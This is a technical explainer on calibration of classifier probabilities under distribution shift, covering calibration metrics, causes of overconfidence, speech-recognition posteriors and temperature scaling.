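# Calibration of classifier probabilities under distribution shift, and error correction by projection onto training outputs

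## What a classifier's probabilities mean and how their reliability is measured

A neural classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal or short slices of speech into speech sounds. Most neural classifiers give every class a probability, which people or other software then act on. A hospital might send a scan to a human reader whenever the most likely class has a probability below 0.8. That rule works only if the probabilities match how often the predictions are correct. They often stop matching when the inputs differ from the training data, which is known as distribution shift. One family of corrections rescales the probabilities. Another, which researchers at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland developed largely for speech recognition, reconstructs a network's output from patterns in its outputs on the training data. Evaluating either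 kind of correction requires some statistics, a little linear algebra and a basic understanding of how speech recognisers work.

### From scores to a posterior vector

The last layer of a classifier computes one raw score for each class. These scores, the logits, can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \ldots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

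$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The results are positive and sum to one. Together they form the posterior vector, so called because it gives the probability of each class once the input is known. The class with the largest probability is the predicted class, and that probability is the confidence.

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into the posterior vector (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 gives (0.867, 0.117, 0.016). The predicted class stays the same, but its confidence rises by 20 percentage points. Softmax guarantees only that the outputs are positive and sum to 1. Whether predictions made with confidence 0.867 are right about 87% of the time depends on what the network learned in training and on the inputs it now receives.

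### What makes a probability right

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. It can't be checked from a single forecast of an 80% chance of rain, only from a long run of forecasts. *Classifier Calibration*, a survey of the field by Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), reproduces a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53% of them, so those forecasts were a little low.

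With more than two classes the idea splits into several definitions. Write $\mathbf{p}$ for the posterior vector, $Y$ for the true class and $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted one. Top-class calibration, also known as confidence calibration, concerns only the largest entry:

$$P(Y = \hat{Y} \mid \max_k p_k = \alpha) = \alpha$$

Per-class calibration makes the same demand of every class separately: of all inputs to which the network gives probability $s$ for class $k$, a share $s$ must belong to class $k$. Whole-vector calibration requires every entry to be right at once, among all inputs that receive the same vector $\mathbf{s}$:

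$$P(Y = k \mid \mathbf{p} = \mathbf{s}) = s_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

The differences are large in practice. Suppose a network outputs (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) for a thousand inputs, of which 400 belong to the first class, 600 to the second and none to the third. Top-class calibration is perfect, but the other two probabilities are badly wrong. *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (2019) uses the same vector to show that top-class calibration guarantees only that the predicted class is right 40% of the time in the long run. Per-class calibration would detect the error here, but it can miss others. Silva Filho and colleagues construct 40 inputs on which every class is calibrated separately, yet the prediction is right for only 7 of the 20 inputs with a confidence of 0.4. Per-class calibration pools every input that gets 0.4 for a given class, including inputs where some other class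 got 0.6, and the errors cancel.

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that top-class calibration is the most common form in the literature, but warns that it may not be enough where an unlikely outcome would have severe consequences. It is not enough for a speech recogniser either, because later stages of the system use the whole probability vector, and a good top-class score doesn't show whether the other probabilities are calibrated. Whole-vector calibration is nearly impossible to test with many classes, and speech recognisers have hundreds or thousands. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that the number of samples needed to distinguish a perfectly calibrated classifier from a badly calibrated one grows exponentially with the number of classes.

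### Measuring the gap

Confidence varies continuously, so hardly any two predictions share exactly the same value. The usual remedy is to sort predictions into bins by confidence, compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps with each bin weighted by its size. This is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, took as their main measure. For $n$ predictions in bins $B_1, \ldots, B_M$,

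$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions with a confidence of 0.9, of which seven are right, and ten with a confidence of 0.6, of which six are right. With each group in its own bin, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 in the first bin and zero in the second. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

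The ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. Suppose eight of the predictions at 0.6 had been right instead of six. With two bins, confidence and accuracy differ by 0.2 in each, one from overconfidence and one from underconfidence, so the ECE is 0.20. With a single bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so the ECE is zero. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) repeats the warning that binning can miss some forms of miscalibration, and Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, add that the ECE is sensitive to small test sets. An ECE is hard to interpret without its binning scheme and sample size.

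A deeper problem is that a useless classifier can have an ECE of zero. Log loss and the Brier score do not have this defect, and neither needs bins. Log loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gave to the true class. The Brier score is the squared distance between the posterior vector and a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. Both are strictly proper scoring rules: on average, only the true probabilities achieve the lowest score. They differ in how they treat extreme mistakes. A single zero for the true class makes the log loss infinite, whereas the Brier score is bounded. (Brier scores from different papers need care. Silva Filho and colleagues sum over the classes, so that the score runs from 0 to 2, while Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, divide that sum by the number of classes.)

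The table below applies all three measures to the event "the predicted class is right", using natural logarithms and, for the Brier score, a single squared difference. Every row describes a classifier that gets 13 of 20 predictions right.

| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on ten (seven right), 0.6 on ten (six right) | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.72 |
| The same groups, at 0.7 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.64 |
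| 0.65 on all twenty | 0 | 0.228 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 on the 13 right, 0.4 on the 7 wrong | 0.27 | 0.082 | 0.32 |

The last classifier has the worst ECE but by far the best scores. A user who discarded every prediction with a probability below 0.5 would remove all of its errors. The classifier that assigns 0.65 to every prediction is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help that user find errors. Ferrer and Ramos make the same point with a classifier that ignores its input and always outputs the overall class frequencies.

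The Brier score separates into parts that show where such differences come from, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the split step by step. Let bin $m$ hold a share $w_m$ of the predictions, with stated probability $c_m$ and observed frequency $a_m$, and let $\bar{a}$ be the overall frequency. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \bar{a}(1-\bar{a}) + \sum_m w_m (a_m - c_m)^2 - \sum_m w_m (a_m - \bar{a})^2$$

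The opening term depends only on how often the event occurs. The first sum, reliability, is the penalty for miscalibration. The second sum, resolution, lowers the score when the classifier sorts cases into groups with different outcomes. For the first row of the table, the score is 0.2275 + 0.02 − 0.0025 = 0.245. The penalty for overconfidence is eight times the reduction from resolution, so the classifier scores worse than a constant prediction of 0.65. Log loss splits in a similar way. According to *V-ECE* (2026), its calibration part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, instead of the squared distance.

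Ferrer and Ramos conclude that calibration measures should not be used to judge how good a system's probabilities are, only to decide during development whether a recalibration step is worth adding. This is convincing advice for choosing between two finished systems. It is less convincing for diagnosing failures under distribution shift, where a worse score may come from lost information or from bad scaling, which need different repairs.

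The same kind of split limits after-the-fact correction. Silva Filho and colleagues give an example of ten inputs in three classes, on which a model has a Brier score of 0.71. Replacing each posterior vector with the class frequencies observed for that vector lowers the score to 0.52. A model that output the true probabilities for each input would score 0.45. Correcting the vectors can't remove the remaining 0.07, because the model gave the same vector to inputs with different true probabilities. Any correction that takes only a posterior vector as input, whether by rescaling or by projection, can at best match the score obtained by substituting the observed class frequencies.

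Accuracy and calibration can therefore change independently. Doubling the logits above changed the confidence of a prediction but not the prediction itself. Guo and colleagues observed something similar while training a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. During one stretch, the network's test error fell from 29% to 27% while its log loss on the same test images got worse. They reported that modern networks, unlike those of a decade before, were poorly calibrated. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, later compared 180 image models and found that some of the newest architectures were both highly accurate and well calibrated. On images with added blur, pixelation and similar damage, however, accuracy and calibration generally got worse together.

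### Two ways in which data shift

Blurred images are an example of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes but the relation between an input and its class, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. Roschewitz and colleagues test a medical example, in which a network that classifies tissue slides receives slides from laboratories with a different staining protocol. The colours differ from those in the training data, but the same tissue still belongs to the same class.

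Label shift is a change in how common the classes are. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, give the example of a diagnostic model that moves to a hospital where the same disease has a different prevalence. Here $p(y)$ changes, while $p(x \mid y)$, the appearance of a typical case, does not. With $s$ for the source data and $t$ for the target data, Bayes' theorem gives the new probabilities:

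$$p_t(y \mid x) \propto p_s(y \mid x)\,\frac{p_t(y)}{p_s(y)}$$

The effect can be large. Suppose 10% of patients in the training data had the disease, and 40% have it at the new hospital. If the model correctly gave a scan a probability of 0.5 under the old conditions, a patient with the same scan at the new hospital has a 0.86 probability of disease. The model still outputs 0.5 because the scan looks the same.

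Real shifts tend to mix these types. In the chest X-ray data that Roschewitz and colleagues use, the scanner, the patient population and the prevalence of disease all change at once.

### Subspaces, projection and effective rank

Projection methods treat posterior vectors as points in space. For a three-class classifier, each posterior vector is a point in three dimensions whose coordinates are the three class probabilities. A thousand inputs give a cloud of a thousand points.

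In this picture, a subspace is a straight line or flat sheet that passes through the corner and extends infinitely. If all the dots lie close to one sheet, two numbers locate each dot nearly as well as three. With 4,000 classes, the room has 4,000 dimensions, but the geometry is the same, and the "sheet" might have a few dozen dimensions.

Orthogonal projection moves each dot to the nearest point of the sheet, which means along the perpendicular. If the columns of a matrix $U$ are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the subspace, the projection of $\mathbf{p}$ is

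$$\hat{\mathbf{p}} = U U^{\top} \mathbf{p}$$

and the residual is what remains, $\mathbf{p} - \hat{\mathbf{p}}$. Take the sheet of all points whose second and third coordinates are equal. The vector (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) lands on (0.7, 0.15, 0.15), with a residual of (0, 0.05, −0.05). If the true second and third probabilities were equal, the projection has removed an error. If they were 0.2 and 0.1, it has added one. The geometry cannot distinguish these cases, and the argument for projection rests on reasons to expect the first. Nor does a projected vector always remain a valid set of probabilities. Projecting the same vector onto the line along the first edge gives (0.7, 0, 0), which no longer sums to one.

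Singular value decomposition is a standard way to find a good sheet. It treats the cloud as a matrix with one posterior vector per column, and finds the direction in which the cloud extends furthest from the origin, then the furthest direction perpendicular to that one, and so on. Each direction has a singular value, which measures the extent. The effective rank is the number of singular values needed to keep a set share of the variability, usually 95%, where variability is measured by the squares of the singular values. If the singular values are 10, 3, 1 and 0.5, their squares are 100, 9, 1 and 0.25. The first direction holds 91% of the total and the first two hold 99%, so the effective rank is 2 even though the cloud fills four dimensions. Adding up the singular values without squaring them would give an effective rank of 3. Effective ranks are therefore comparable only if they were computed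 the same way.

### The speech recogniser behind most of the experiments

Most experiments with projected posterior vectors used one type of speech recogniser. Dighe's doctoral thesis from Idiap, *Sparse and Low-rank Modeling for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), describes it in detail. The system cuts a recording into frames, one about every 10 milliseconds, and computes each frame's acoustic features from a 25-millisecond window. The features are typically the energies in 40 frequency bands, spaced to imitate human hearing. A neural network takes the features of a frame and its neighbours and outputs a posterior vector.

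The classes in that vector are senones. English has about 40 phonemes, or distinct speech sounds, but a phoneme sounds different depending on its neighbors, and its beginning, middle and end also differ. Giving every combination of phoneme, neighbors and position its own class would create far too many classes to train. A decision tree therefore groups the combinations that sound alike, and each group is a senone.

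Next comes the search for words, which relies on a hidden Markov model. Such a model treats speech as a walk through a chain of unobserved states, here the senones. It assumes that each step depends only on the current state, and that the sound of each frame depends only on the state at that moment. The model needs to know how likely a sound $x$ is given a senone $q$, whereas the network supplies the reverse. Bayes' theorem converts one to the other, up to a factor that is the same for all senones:

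$$\frac{p(x \mid q)}{p(x)} = \frac{P(q \mid x)}{P(q)}$$

The search combines these ratios over all frames with the probabilities of moving between states and a language model's scores for word sequences, then returns the best path.

Dividing by $P(q)$, the senone's frequency in the training data, makes the small entries of the posterior vector matter. A senone that accounts for 1 in 100 frames and receives a posterior of 0.9 gets a ratio of 90, while one that accounts for 1 in 10,000 frames needs a posterior of only 0.01 to get a ratio of 100. Top-class calibration would not detect an error in that 0.01 posterior.

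Training the network requires a correct senone for every frame, and there are too many frames to label by hand, so forced alignment produces the labels. An older, simpler recogniser takes the recording and its transcript and finds the most probable placement of the transcript's senones along the frames. Each frame's training label is a vector with 1 for the aligned senone and 0 for the rest. A prediction therefore counts as correct in these experiments if it matches the older recogniser's alignment, which may be off by a frame or two where one sound runs into the next.

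The word error rate, the usual measure of the final output, is the number of inserted, deleted and substituted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Like accuracy, it is based on errors in decisions, so a lower rate is not evidence of better calibration.

Numbers'95, one of two speech collections that recur in this work, contains digits and numbers spoken over the telephone, such as phone numbers, postcodes and birthdays. Dighe uses the part containing only the 30 most frequent words, with 6.2 hours of speech for training and 2.3 for testing. The network for this task has 557 senones.

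The AMI meeting corpus is much harder. It contains about 100 hours of unscripted English meetings, recorded in three rooms in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Switzerland. Most of the speakers are not native English speakers, and they often talk over one another. Dighe trains on roughly 81 hours, with a pronunciation dictionary of about 47,000 words and 4,007 senones. Each participant wore a headset microphone while other microphones recorded from a distance, which gives synchronised clean and distant recordings of the same words, the latter with echo and room noise. Moving from the clean recordings to the distant ones is a natural test of distribution shift. The shift is not purely covariate, because echo carries one sound into the frames of the next, so similar features can belong to different senones in the two recordings.

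## Why probabilities go wrong on unfamiliar inputs

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the log loss on the training examples, so it constrains the outputs only at or near those examples. A network trained on headset recordings still outputs a posterior vector for a frame full of echo, but no training example has pushed that vector towards the right answer. The output depends on how the learned function happens to extrapolate beyond the training data.

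In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained three small networks to reproduce $x^2$ for inputs between −3 and 3, then ran them on inputs from −6 to 6. All three fitted the training range almost exactly and went wrong just outside it. The errors depended on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. The ReLU function passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The ReLU network continued in a straight line, roughly $6x - 9$, which gives 27 at $x = 6$ instead of 36. A network with sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

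### A forced choice among known classes

Softmax also makes the class probabilities sum to one even when no class fits the input. It uses only the differences between logits, so logits of −10, −12 and −14 give the same probabilities as logits of 4, 2 and 0. If a network gave every class a low score when an input resembled none of them, softmax would discard that information.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) measured the average confidence of image classifiers on pictures that mostly belong to none of their classes. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and SVHN contains photographed house numbers. CIFAR-10 contains photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-100 is a similar dataset with 100 classes. The noise images are blurred random pixels. For the last column, a search changed each noise image slightly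 to raise the network's confidence.

| Trained on | Own test images | Other image collections | Noise | Noise altered to raise confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (10 classes) | 0.99 | 0.49–0.82 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| SVHN (10 classes) | 0.98 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.95 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.75 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

Confidence falls on unfamiliar images, but not nearly enough. When the digit classifier is shown handwritten letters, its confidence is 0.82, even though it can't be right about any of them. An even split over the ten classes would give a confidence of 0.1.

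### Confidence that grows with distance

Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 1 as an input moves away from the data in almost any fixed direction. Their proof starts from the fact that every ReLU unit is either on or off for a given input. As long as the on/off pattern stays the same, the network only multiplies and adds, so its logits are $f(x) = Vx + a$, where the matrix $V$ has one row $v_k$ for each class. A network has finitely many patterns, and the inputs that share a pattern form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it.

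Now scale an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$, which moves it along a straight line away from the origin. The line can't return to a region that it has left, and there are only finitely many regions, so it eventually stays in one forever. In that last region, let $k$ be the class for which $v_k \cdot x$ is largest. Its probability is

$$\frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_{r} e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{r \neq k} e^{-\alpha (v_k - v_r)\cdot x \,-\, (a_k - a_r)}} \;\longrightarrow\; 1 \quad \text{as } \alpha \to \infty$$

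because every exponent goes to minus infinity. The theorem covers networks built from fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU or similar piecewise linear units. It requires that no two rows of $V$ be identical in any region, since two classes with identical rows would keep a constant gap. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network. "Almost any" direction excludes only exact ties.

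Suppose a network has two classes and the gap between their logits is half the input's distance from the origin. At distance 2 the gap is 1 and the confidence is 0.73. The confidence rises to 0.993 at distance 10 and 0.99995 at distance 20. If all the logits were halved, the network would still reach 0.993, but at distance 20. A very high confidence also doesn't show how far away the input is. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, a 2026 paper on prediction sets, attributes this to the sensitivity of the top probability $p$ to its own logit, which is $p(1-p)$ and falls from 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ to 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$. Beyond that point, the paper notes, inputs at distance $d$ and $10d$ get practically the same score.

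The theorem applies to inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues therefore multiplied random noise images by the smallest factor that brought the confidence to 99.9%, then clipped the pixels to the valid range. The median factor was 1.5 for the MNIST network, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. After clipping, at least 98.7% of the images still got a confidence above 95%, so a bounded range does not by itself prevent confident errors. These images are unusual, though, since multiplying uniform noise by 28 and clipping it sets about 96% of the pixel values to the maximum. The test shows that confident errors exist among valid images, but it does not show that a camera would often produce such images.

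Training can make the problem appear only further from the training data. When Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give low confidence on noise and nearby inputs, the median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence on CIFAR-10 rose from 8.1 to 45.3, but scaling could still produce that confidence. A radial basis function network avoids the problem because each logit is a weighted sum of bump-shaped functions centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, these functions approach zero, so the logits do too, and softmax gives every class nearly the same probability.

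Newer activation functions don't obviously help. GELU, common in the transformer networks behind language models, is a smooth relative of ReLU that flattens out on one side. Rocha and colleagues found that 14 of 15 trained GELU networks still grew without bound on both sides, because each contained some units that grow in one direction and some that grow in the other. These networks output a number rather than a class, but logits that grow in this way would also drive softmax towards 1.

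### Training past the point of correct classification

Like distance, training with log loss enlarges logits. Log loss reaches zero only if the true class has a probability of exactly 1, which no finite logits can give. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all its logits by a number above 1 lowers the training loss without changing any predicted class.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out the consequences for a linear classifier whose two classes a flat boundary can separate. They assume gradient descent with a small fixed step and no penalty on large weights. After $t$ steps, the weights are

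$$w(t) = \hat{w} \log t + \rho(t)$$

Here $\hat{w}$ points in the direction that leaves the widest margin between the classes, and the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The direction of the weights therefore settles down while their length keeps growing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, likewise describes late training as mostly increasing the length of the weights and only slowly rotating their direction.

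This growth increases the log loss on test inputs that fall on the wrong side of the boundary. Suppose $\hat{w} \cdot x = -0.3$ for an input whose true class is the positive one, and ignore the remainder. The predicted probability of the true class is then $1/(1 + t^{0.3})$, which is 0.11 after a thousand steps and 0.016 after a million. The predicted class is wrong at both points, but the log loss nearly doubles, from 2.2 to 4.2.

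Deep networks show the same pattern. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, followed a 50-layer network through 350 passes over the CIFAR-10 training images. After pass 150, the average log loss on the test images rose, entirely because of misclassified images, on which the network was growing more confident. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, studied small networks that learned arithmetic with remainders. Once training accuracy reached 100%, the training updates lined up strongly with the direction that only scales up the logits. As the logits grow, the correct class's logit can come to lead every other by about 16, at which point 32-bit arithmetic rounds its probability to exactly 1. The loss is then exactly zero, the correct class stops contributing to the updates, and learning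 can stall.

Prieto and colleagues also designed a training method that removes the part of each update that points along a layer's current weights. Hedges (2025), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration*, used it to test whether blocking this growth improves calibration. Over 20 runs on a tenth of CIFAR-10, accuracy was about 75% with or without the method, while average confidence fell only from 92.0% to 91.4%, leaving the network overconfident by about 16 percentage points. In a wider network, the largest logit shrank from 12.1 to 8.7 on average, but confidence again fell by only about a point because the softmax output was already near its maximum. The main experiment is a weak test of how weight growth affects calibration, since the weights ended up equally large with and without the method.

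Other evidence suggests several causes. Guo and colleagues found that calibration got worse as networks became deeper and wider. Calibration kept improving with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, even after accuracy had peaked. They did not claim causation. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* cites a proof that logistic regression and some similar classifiers are overconfident even with few parameters and plenty of data, so memorising the training set can't be the whole explanation.

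All of this happens even without distribution shift. A shift makes it worse, because more inputs fall on the wrong side of a decision boundary while the logits keep the scale set during training.

### When classes become rarer or more common

Under label shift the posterior vector goes wrong for a simpler reason: it has the old class frequencies built in. The correction, which multiplies each posterior by $p_t(y)/p_s(y)$, comes from applying Bayes' theorem twice. On the source data,

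$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{p_s(y \mid x)\, p_s(x)}{p_s(y)}$$

Label shift leaves $p(x \mid y)$ unchanged, so the same expression can go into Bayes' theorem for the target data:

$$p_t(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\, p_t(y)}{p_t(x)} = p_s(y \mid x)\, \frac{p_t(y)}{p_s(y)}\, \frac{p_s(x)}{p_t(x)}$$

The last fraction is the same for every class, so dividing the results by their sum cancels it.

Suppose a network trained on equal numbers of examples from two classes gives one class a probability of 0.8, but that class makes up only 10% of cases in use. To correct for this, multiply each class's probability by its frequency in use and divide by its frequency in training. The weights are then 0.8 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.16 for the first class and 0.2 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.36 for the other. The first class's corrected probability is 0.16/0.52 = 0.31, so the prediction changes to the other class. A speech recogniser performs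 half of this correction when it divides each posterior by the senone's training frequency. The hidden Markov model and the language model then supply new probabilities for the senones.

The formula is exact only if the original probabilities were right. If the network had overstated that 0.8 as 0.95, the corrected value would be 0.68, and the prediction would not flip. The new class frequencies are also usually unknown. A standard method for estimating them starts from the old frequencies, corrects every posterior vector, averages the results to get new frequencies, and repeats until they settle. Zhang and colleagues point out that this method finds the right frequencies only if the whole posterior vector is calibrated. Their own method starts from the predicted classes of the most confident inputs, then works through the rest in order of confidence. It estimated class frequencies better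 than the standard method on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But because it relies on confident predictions, it would start from a bad estimate if the inputs had also changed in a way that produced confident mistakes. Both methods assume that $p(x \mid y)$ is unchanged, and this assumption fails in chest X-rays, where Roschewitz and colleagues saw scanners and disease rates change together.

### Outputs that drift towards a constant

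Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs became less like the training data, a network's outputs often drifted towards one constant prediction, the best it could make without using the input. For a classifier trained with log loss, that constant is the vector of class frequencies in the training data. By contrast, the ReLU theorem suggests that strange inputs should get extreme probabilities.

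Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets of images and text, with shifts that ranged from added blur to sketches in place of photographs. They measured each shift by how easily a simple separate classifier could tell the new inputs from the training inputs. The easier that was, the closer the network's outputs were to the constant. The comparison for Amazon reviews is less convincing than the others because it included only the shifted examples that the network misclassified, and such examples may well get less decisive outputs anyway.

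Kang and colleagues propose an explanation based on the network's internal features, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Trained weight matrices mostly amplify a few directions, and features from familiar inputs lie largely along them. Features from unfamiliar inputs fit those directions less well, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. Eventually the output depends mainly on the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of input. Kang and colleagues measured this shrinkage in networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. When they set the features at a late layer to zero in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the output was close to the class frequencies in the training data.

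Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two findings by arguing that runaway outputs occur only in networks that predict unbounded numbers and have no normalisation layers, which keep features within a standard range. This explanation doesn't quite work for classifiers, because softmax keeps probabilities between 0 and 1 but doesn't stop one of them from approaching 1. Kang and colleagues also saw similar trends with and without normalisation.

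A better explanation is that the two results concern different changes to the input. Hein and colleagues increase an input's size without changing its direction, while Kang and colleagues mostly change what the input looks like and keep its size in the usual range. Both effects can occur in one network. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by 100 multiplies every logit by 100. An unfamiliar input might produce a logit gap of only 0.05 between two classes, which gives a confidence of 0.51. Multiplying that input by 100 raises the gap to 5 and the confidence to 0.993.

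Deliberate changes to an image can be another exception. When Kang and colleagues altered digits to fool a classifier, the features grew instead of shrinking, and the outputs moved away from the constant. The altered noise in the table above fits this pattern. Accidental changes can have the same effect. A network that estimated age from photographs drifted towards the constant when the faces were blurred, but speckled noise made it predict higher ages, perhaps because the uneven texture resembled wrinkles. So drift is likely when a shift removes the patterns that the network relies on, and high confidence is likely when a shift imitates or exaggerates them. No one has a reliable way to tell in advance which will happen, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge about their own finding.

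As a classifier's outputs drift toward the training frequencies, its confidence falls, but it isn't necessarily calibrated, because accuracy can fall faster. If the drift were complete in a speech recogniser, each senone's posterior would equal its training frequency, so the ratio of the two would be 1 for every senone. The frame would then provide no evidence for one senone over another, and the recogniser would have to rely on neighbouring frames and the language model.

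### Confident mistakes and scattered probability

These causes produce two kinds of error. In a confident mistake, the classifier puts most of the probability on one wrong class, as happens when distance or long training makes the logits large. In a scattered error, the correct class may still have the highest probability, but a good part of the probability goes to classes unrelated to the input.

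Entropy is a common measure of how spread out a classifier's probabilities are. Dividing it by the logarithm of the number of classes normalises it to a scale from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 1, when all classes share it equally. *Low-Rank Representation of Nearest Neighbor Posterior Probabilities* (Luyet, Dighe and colleagues, 2016) compared the entropies of correctly and incorrectly classified frames from the digits part of Numbers'95, using a network with 557 output classes, called senones. The mean normalised entropy was 0.15 for the 68% of frames that the network classified correctly and 0.30 for the 32% that it got wrong. Those values are equivalent to an even split over about 2.6 and 6.7 senones respectively.

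Wrong frames are more spread out on average, but 0.30 is still far from 1. The comparison is also limited as evidence about unfamiliar inputs, because the frames come from the same collection as the training data and "wrong" means a disagreement with the forced alignment.

Entropy also doesn't show which senones received the probability. A frame on the border between two sounds might reasonably get 0.5 for each of two senones, which gives a normalised entropy of only 0.11. A correct prediction at 0.7, with the other 0.3 spread evenly over the remaining 556 senones, has an entropy of 0.40, which is higher than the average for wrong frames. Each of those 556 irrelevant senones gets only about 0.00054. But the recogniser divides this by the senone's frequency in training, so a senone that accounts for 1 in 10,000 training frames gets a ratio of 5.4, which the recogniser treats as evidence for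 it.

Luyet and colleagues interpret such leakage as sparse, unstructured noise on top of a better posterior vector. On this view, patterns that recur across many frames reflect real features of speech, and a correction should keep them and discard the rest. This hypothesis may not always hold, because drift towards a constant also spreads probability over many classes, but in much the same proportions every time. A method that looks for recurring patterns in the shifted outputs could therefore keep the drift as if it were signal.

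Rescaling the logits doesn't correct scattered probability well. Suppose two plausible senones have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25, and the other 0.30 is scattered over the remaining 555. Doubling the logits removes nearly all of the scatter and gives the two senones 0.76 and 0.24, but it also raises the ratio between them from 1.8 to 3.2. If only the scatter was wrong, the correct probabilities were 0.64 and 0.36. Recovering them requires knowing which classes belong together, which might be learned from outputs on the training data.

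Shrinking the logits makes a confident mistake less harmful, but comparing the prediction with training outputs may not reveal the mistake at all. *Explorations of the Softmax Space* (2025) proposes judging a prediction by its distance from the average posterior vector of correct predictions in each class, and finds that unfamiliar images tend to lie farther away. But a vector with 0.99 on the wrong class lies very close to that class's average. Nothing in the vector distinguishes it from a correct prediction of that class, so a projection learned from training outputs would leave it almost unchanged.

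## Rescaling the probabilities: temperature scaling and methods that allow for shift

The simplest repair for oversized logits is to shrink them all by the same factor. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

With logits of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives the ordinary softmax output, (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). A temperature of 2 halves the logits to 1, 0.5 and 0, which gives (0.51, 0.31, 0.19). Higher temperatures bring the probabilities closer to equal, while temperatures near zero put almost all the probability on the top class.

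Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling the standard method for neural networks in 2017, but Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the idea to 1958, when the statistician David Cox used the same parameter to test whether two-class forecasts were calibrated. They also show that the method works without the logits, because raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and dividing by the sum of these powers gives the same result.

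### Fitting the temperature

Fitting the temperature requires a calibration set of labelled examples that the network did not train on. A search then finds the temperature with the lowest average log loss on those examples. Suppose 100 calibration inputs all get logits of 2, 1 and 0, and 51 of them belong to the first class, 30 to the second and 19 to the third. The average log loss is 1.088 at a temperature of 1, 1.020 at 2 and 1.039 at 4. The minimum is at 2, where the probabilities nearly equal the class frequencies. Real inputs get many different logits, so the best single temperature is a compromise among them.

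Mattei and Loureiro prove that the log loss is a convex function of $1/T$, which makes the search easy. At the minimum, the observed log loss equals the log loss expected if the probabilities were correct. In the example, the expected average log loss at a temperature of 1 is 0.83, well below the observed 1.09. At a temperature of 2, both are 1.02. The method fails if the network classifies every calibration example correctly, because the log loss then keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero. This can happen by chance in a small calibration set, so Mattei and Loureiro suggest ruling out temperatures below 1.

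Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class. The ratio between two classes' probabilities is

$$\frac{p_i(T)}{p_j(T)} = e^{(z_i - z_j)/T}$$

which is above 1 whenever $z_i$ is larger than $z_j$, at any positive temperature. The order of the classes therefore stays the same, and so does the accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property.

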